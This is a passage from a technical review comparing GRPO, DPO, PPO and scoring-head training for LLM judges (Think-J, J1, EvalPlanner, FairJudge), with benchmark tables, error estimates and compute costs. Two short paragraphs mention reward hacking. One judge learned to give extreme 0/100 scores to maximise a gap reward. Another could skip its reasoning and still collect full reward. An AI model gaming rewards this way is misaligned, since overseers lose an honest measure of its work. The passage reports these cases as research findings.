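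For GRPO, the judge wrote eight judgments of each answer pair. A correct verdict earned 1 point, and a judgment in the wrong format lost half a point. The table gives RewardBench scores after training on HelpSteer2-Preference, except in the first two rows.

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 77.4% |
| Supervised, on the 707 judgments only | 76.5% | 80.0% |
| Supervised, on correct judgments | 74.8% | 79.8% |
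| Supervised, on verdicts alone | 54.6% | 83.5% |
| Scoring head | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| DPO | 83.2% | 83.3% |
| GRPO | 84.1% | 85.3% |

GRPO scored higher than DPO with both models. The standard error of the difference is about 1 point if the judges' errors are independent, so the 0.9-point gap for Llama could easily be chance. The 2.0-point gap for Qwen is better evidence, though it comes from one run of each method. Most of the Qwen gap came from hard chat prompts (78.6% against 74.2%) and safety (85.9% against 83.5%), while the reasoning scores were nearly equal.

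GRPO used more computation than DPO, making ten passes over its data compared with DPO's two. With 9,832 training examples, GRPO training generated about 790,000 judgments, while DPO needed about 20,000 if the judge and the helper each wrote one per example. Unlike the DPO prompt, the published GRPO prompt also includes a question about how strongly the judge prefers the better answer.

More rounds of DPO might not have closed the gap. The Llama judge scored 83.2% after one round, 82.5% after two and 83.2% after three. On HH-RLHF, another set of human preferences, the scores after each round were 77.3%, 78.4% and 78.9%. But each round added few judgments, so these results don't show how well DPO could have done with 790,000 judgments.

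### How the starting judgments changed the result

The better algorithm for Llama depended on how the judge had learned to write during supervised fine-tuning.

| Supervised fine-tuning before the main training | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 80.8% |
| R1's full judgments, including the long reasoning | 81.4% | 78.7% |
| R1's short explanations only | 83.2% | 84.1% |

With the full judgments, DPO scored 2.7 points higher than GRPO, more than twice the standard error. Changing the starting judgments moved GRPO's score by up to 5.4 points, while the choice of algorithm changed the score by only 0.9 points in the best case.

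Huang and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning doesn't necessarily make a judge more accurate. Longer reasoning may also make GRPO harder to use. GRPO gives every token in a judgment the same advantage, so the few steps that decide the verdict make up a smaller share of the training update when the judgment is long. The judge could also write at most 3,072 tokens during GRPO, so some long judgments may have been cut off before the verdict. There is no direct evidence for either explanation.

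### Scoring heads, verdicts alone and wrong labels

A scoring head did almost as well as GRPO with Llama but 8 points worse with Qwen. Giving the scoring head a critique to read, as Critique-out-Loud does, lowered the Llama score to 80.6% and left the Qwen score at 77.3%. On RewardBench's reasoning section, the scoring head reached 91.8% with Llama and 61.4% with Qwen, while the GRPO judge reached 77.8% and 80.4%. These results don't show that either scores or written judgments are better in general.

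Supervised fine-tuning on verdicts alone takes the least work of the methods in the table. It did as well as DPO with Qwen but ended near chance with Llama. It is worth trying before building judgment pairs, because a good result would save much of the work.

Huang and colleagues also tested how wrong labels affect the judges. They divided HH-RLHF into four groups by how much higher a separate reward model scored the preferred answer than the other one, then trained on each group. On the two groups with the best labels, the scoring head did as well as Think-J or better. On the others, its accuracy fell sharply, even below random guessing, while Think-J's stayed fairly stable.

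Accuracy below chance suggests that many labels in the worst groups were reversed and that the scoring head learned to reproduce them. Huang and colleagues attribute Think-J's stability to its reasoning, but the stability could also come from the 707 clean judgments Think-J learned from before training on the noisy labels. The scoring head trained on the same 707 answer pairs, but they were mixed in with the rest of its data. The test doesn't compare DPO with GRPO.

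### Rewards for format

The format reward made a large difference in Think-J. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen judge trained with GRPO scored 90.5% with the format reward and 79.4% without it, below the 86.5% it scored before any training. The Llama judge scored 84.1% with the reward and 80.3% without it. In J1, by contrast, adding a format reward slightly lowered the average score.

The difference may come from how badly formatted judgments are rewarded. Suppose that six of eight judgments are right, one is wrong but readable, and one is formatted so badly that a program can't find its verdict. If the last two both earn 0, GRPO gives each an advantage of −1.73. Subtracting half a point for the bad format changes the advantage to −1.24 for the readable judgment and −2.14 for the unreadable one. This helps only if unreadable judgments are common, and they may have been rare in J1.

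The revised *Think-J*, which Huang, He and colleagues (2026) published at the AAAI conference, includes a diagram of the method in which the format check looks for tags around the judge's reasoning. This suggests that, without the check, a judge might instead learn to skip the reasoning and still earn the full reward for a right verdict. A developer could tell which problem they have by counting the unreadable judgments and the ones without reasoning.

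Two other rewards were less successful. One depended on how well the judge estimated the strength of the preference on a scale from 1 to 3. It raised the 32-billion-parameter judge's score from 89.5% to 90.5%, but in the conference version it lowered the 7-billion-parameter judge's score from 85.3% to 84.5%. For the other, the judge scored both answers and received a higher reward for a wider gap between the scores. The judge learned to give scores of 0 and 100, and its accuracy fell to 82.0%. As printed, both formulas would reward the opposite of what the text describes, presumably because of sign errors.

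### Duplicated results in Think-J

Huang and colleagues also conclude that PPO is worse than GRPO and Reinforce++, two reinforcement learning algorithms without a value model. They argue that PPO's value model makes training less stable. The table behind this claim has rows that can't all be right.

In the 2025 version, Reinforce++ and GRPO have identical scores for Llama in all four RewardBench categories. For Qwen, PPO's scores are identical to those the paper reports elsewhere for supervised fine-tuning on correct judgments. Two training runs are very unlikely to match to a tenth of a point in every category, so at least one row in each pair is probably a copying error.

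The conference version corrects the first problem, giving Reinforce++ an overall score of 84.0% for Llama, just below GRPO's 84.1%. The PPO row for Qwen still matches the supervised one. The conference version also drops the results for R1's full judgments, in which DPO had beaten GRPO. The earlier version reported format reward results for Llama, and one row matched the DPO row exactly. The conference version replaces them with results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which scored 85.3% with the reward and 81.6% without it.

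That leaves one usable PPO result, 73.2% with Llama. It is lower than the 76.5% from the 707 judgments alone, which suggests that something went wrong in this training run. The PPO run also made half as many passes over the data as GRPO, and the published settings don't include the number of judgments per input. If the model wrote one each time it saw an input, it trained on about 49,000 judgments, a sixteenth of GRPO's total. This single result is poor evidence against value models in general, because CriticGPT was trained successfully with PPO, although with a different kind of reward.

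### J1 and EvalPlanner

Whitehouse and colleagues trained J1 on EvalPlanner's training data, partly to measure the benefit of online reinforcement learning over DPO. The two can be compared at 70 billion parameters.

| | EvalPlanner-Llama-70B | J1-Llama-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct |
| Training data | About 22,000 synthetic answer pairs | The same pairs |
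| Supervised stage | Yes | No |
| Main training | Two rounds of DPO | GRPO |
| Prompt | Write a plan, then apply it | Reason freely, then give a verdict |
| Final version chosen by | 300 held-out examples similar to the training data | RewardBench |

The starting models and labels match, but the prompts, selection rules and supervised stages differ. The next table gives each judge's accuracy and the standard error of the difference, assuming independent errors.

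| Test | Before training | EvalPlanner (DPO) | J1 (GRPO) | J1's lead | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness | 65.7% | 70.2% | 72.9% | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| PPE Preference | 65.9% | 65.6% | 66.3% | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| RewardBench | 85.4% | 93.8% | 93.3% | −0.5 | 0.6 |
| RM-Bench | 69.5% | 82.1% | 82.7% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| JudgeBench | 48.6% | 56.6% | 60.0% | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| FollowBenchEval | 52.2% | 65.4% | 69.3% | 3.9 | 4.6 |

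Only J1's lead on PPE Correctness clearly exceeds sampling error. That lead was largest on MATH problems (86.0% against 81.7%), code (66.0% against 62.2%) and precise instructions (67.3% against 64.3%), and very small on broad knowledge questions (79.0% against 78.4%).

EvalPlanner's lead over J1 on RewardBench is within sampling error. But Whitehouse and colleagues chose J1's final version by its RewardBench score, while Saha and colleagues chose EvalPlanner's without using RewardBench. If both had been chosen the same way, EvalPlanner's lead might have been slightly larger.

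The RM-Bench figures may not be comparable. Saha and colleagues say they counted an answer pair as correct only if the judge was right in both orders, while Whitehouse and colleagues say they tested each pair in one order. Yet both papers report 82.1% for EvalPlanner and 69.5% for the untrained model. If both descriptions are accurate, J1 had the easier test, and its 0.6-point lead would disappear.

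GRPO's advantage was much larger for the 8-billion-parameter judges. On PPE Correctness, J1 scored 59.2%, while EvalPlanner scored about 53%, below the untrained Llama model's 54.7%. J1 also led EvalPlanner by 4.8 points on PPE Preference, 5.3 on RM-Bench and 11.8 on JudgeBench. All these gaps are more than three times their standard errors.

The small EvalPlanner was more consistent than J1, however. On PPE Correctness, swapping the order of the answers changed its verdict on 25.7% of pairs, compared with 36.8% for J1. As a result, its position-consistent accuracy was only 1.8 points lower, at 37.3% against 39.1%. But EvalPlanner made the same wrong choice in both orders much more often, so a developer who compared only how often the verdicts changed would have picked the less accurate judge.

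The 8-billion-parameter EvalPlanner is also a weaker baseline than the larger one. Saha and colleagues developed their recipe with 70-billion-parameter models, and Whitehouse and colleagues give few details of how they adapted it. A small model may write plans too poor to be useful, or may need different DPO settings. The prompt alone probably doesn't explain the gap, because J1-Llama-8B did about as well when its prompt asked for a plan first. Nobody has reported the same check for the 70-billion-parameter J1.

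This comparison favors J1's recipe for judging checkable answers, but it doesn't isolate the effect of GRPO. EvalPlanner's two rounds used judgments from two versions of the judge, while J1 generated new judgments throughout training. J1's advantage could therefore come from using more recent judgments, from the way GRPO weights them, or from omitting the supervised stage.

### Removing one stage at a time

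A developer can also use both algorithms in sequence. *FairJudge* describes an 8-billion-parameter judge trained with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then GRPO. The table shows how often versions of this judge agreed with the reference labels on three tests, including PandaLM, whose labels came from people.

| Version | PandaLM | JudgeLM | FairJudge-Benchmark-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-VL-8B | 69.6% | 73.8% | 66.4% |
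| Without supervised fine-tuning | 74.1% | 76.3% | 68.6% |
| Without DPO | 75.7% | 77.6% | 68.2% |
| Without GRPO | 74.5% | 76.8% | 68.9% |
| All three stages | 76.8% | 78.8% | 71.5% |

Leaving out GRPO lowered the score more than leaving out DPO on two of the tests, and less on the third. The two versions differ by at most 1.2 points. On a test of about 1,000 examples, the standard error of such a difference is about 2 points, so the results don't show that either stage is more valuable.

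The stages also differ in purpose and data. The DPO pairs train the judge to ignore answer order, length and formatting. The GRPO stage rewards, among other things, comparisons that agree with the scores given to the two answers separately. Removing a stage therefore removes its data as well as its algorithm. The results do suggest that the stages can complement each other, since the full sequence had the highest agreement on all three tests.

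### Evidence from general training

Studies of ordinary language model training are less direct evidence, because solving problems is a different task from judging, but they can cover more algorithms and model sizes. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, using the same codebase for every method.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 7B |
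|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 19.6% | 31.2% | 75.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0% | 54.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 85.8% |
| SGRPO | 32.5% | 58.0% | Not tested |

SGRPO is a form of GRPO. SimPO is a variant of DPO that drops the reference model and averages log probabilities over the length of each text. DPO scored higher than SGRPO with the smallest model, but by less than sampling error. At 1.5 billion parameters, SGRPO scored 8.9 points higher than DPO. Among the offline methods, SimPO ranked last at 1.5 billion parameters and first at 7 billion. Li ran no reinforcement learning on the two larger model sizes, so the study doesn't show how GRPO and DPO compare at 7 billion parameters, the size closest to that of most trained judges.

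The choice among online methods mattered more than the choice between online and offline. Two other forms of GRPO scored 39.6% and 5.2% at 1.5 billion parameters, both below DPO. By contrast, none of 19 variants of DPO was significantly better than the original in five runs each, so a developer using DPO probably has little to gain from trying other versions of its loss.

SGRPO's advantage also disappeared on a different test, the harder MATH problems, where it came fourth of the five methods Li compared and only about half a point separated the best from the worst. This resembles J1's results, where the gap between GRPO and DPO was clear on some tests and absent on others.

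Part of the difference on GSM8K came from output format. The untrained 3-billion-parameter model got 62.9% of the problems right when a program searched its whole output for the answer, but only 10.7% when the answer had to be in the required format. At 7 billion parameters, requiring the format lowered the supervised model's measured accuracy by 3.9 points. Judges also have to give their verdicts in a format a program can read, so anyone comparing training methods should report the share of unreadable outputs alongside accuracy.

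Other studies disagree about the value of fresh outputs. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that DPO with fresh outputs performed about as well as GRPO, and that both did much better than DPO with stored ones. If this holds for judges, fresh judgments matter more than the choice between the two losses. In *CroCo* (2026), however, offline DPO beat online training.

### What the methods cost

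DPO doesn't always take less compute than reinforcement learning. In Think-J, GRPO generated about 40 times as many judgments as DPO and ran on 16 GPUs. But EvalPlanner sampled about 870,000 judgments before DPO training, while J1 generated about 220,000 in each pass over its data during reinforcement learning. J1 would have needed about four passes to generate as many as EvalPlanner. J1 used 8 A100 GPUs for its small judge and 64 for its large one, but the paper doesn't report the training time, so a full comparison isn't possible.

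Li reports a smaller difference in hardware, with one GPU for each offline run and two for each reinforcement learning run. The roughly 240 runs took about 235 GPU-hours in total. At that scale, experiments with small models can be repeated several times, but the compute needed rises quickly with larger models and longer judgments.

DPO can reuse stored judgments, which helps most when a developer wants to try many settings. EvalPlanner's first round needs about 200,000 judgments, and these could be used for ten runs with different values of β. Ten J1 runs would need at least 2.2 million judgments, because each version of the judge has to generate its own. Later rounds of DPO lose this advantage because their judgments depend on the result of the first round.

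Using a judge that writes critiques can soon take more compute than training it. On one consumer GPU, the 8-billion-parameter judge in *FairJudge* took almost 17 minutes to give 1,000 judgments with reasons, but 79 seconds to give only its verdicts. At that rate, a million judgments would take nearly 12 days with reasons and less than a day without. Training each Think-J judge with GRPO used slightly fewer than a million judgments.
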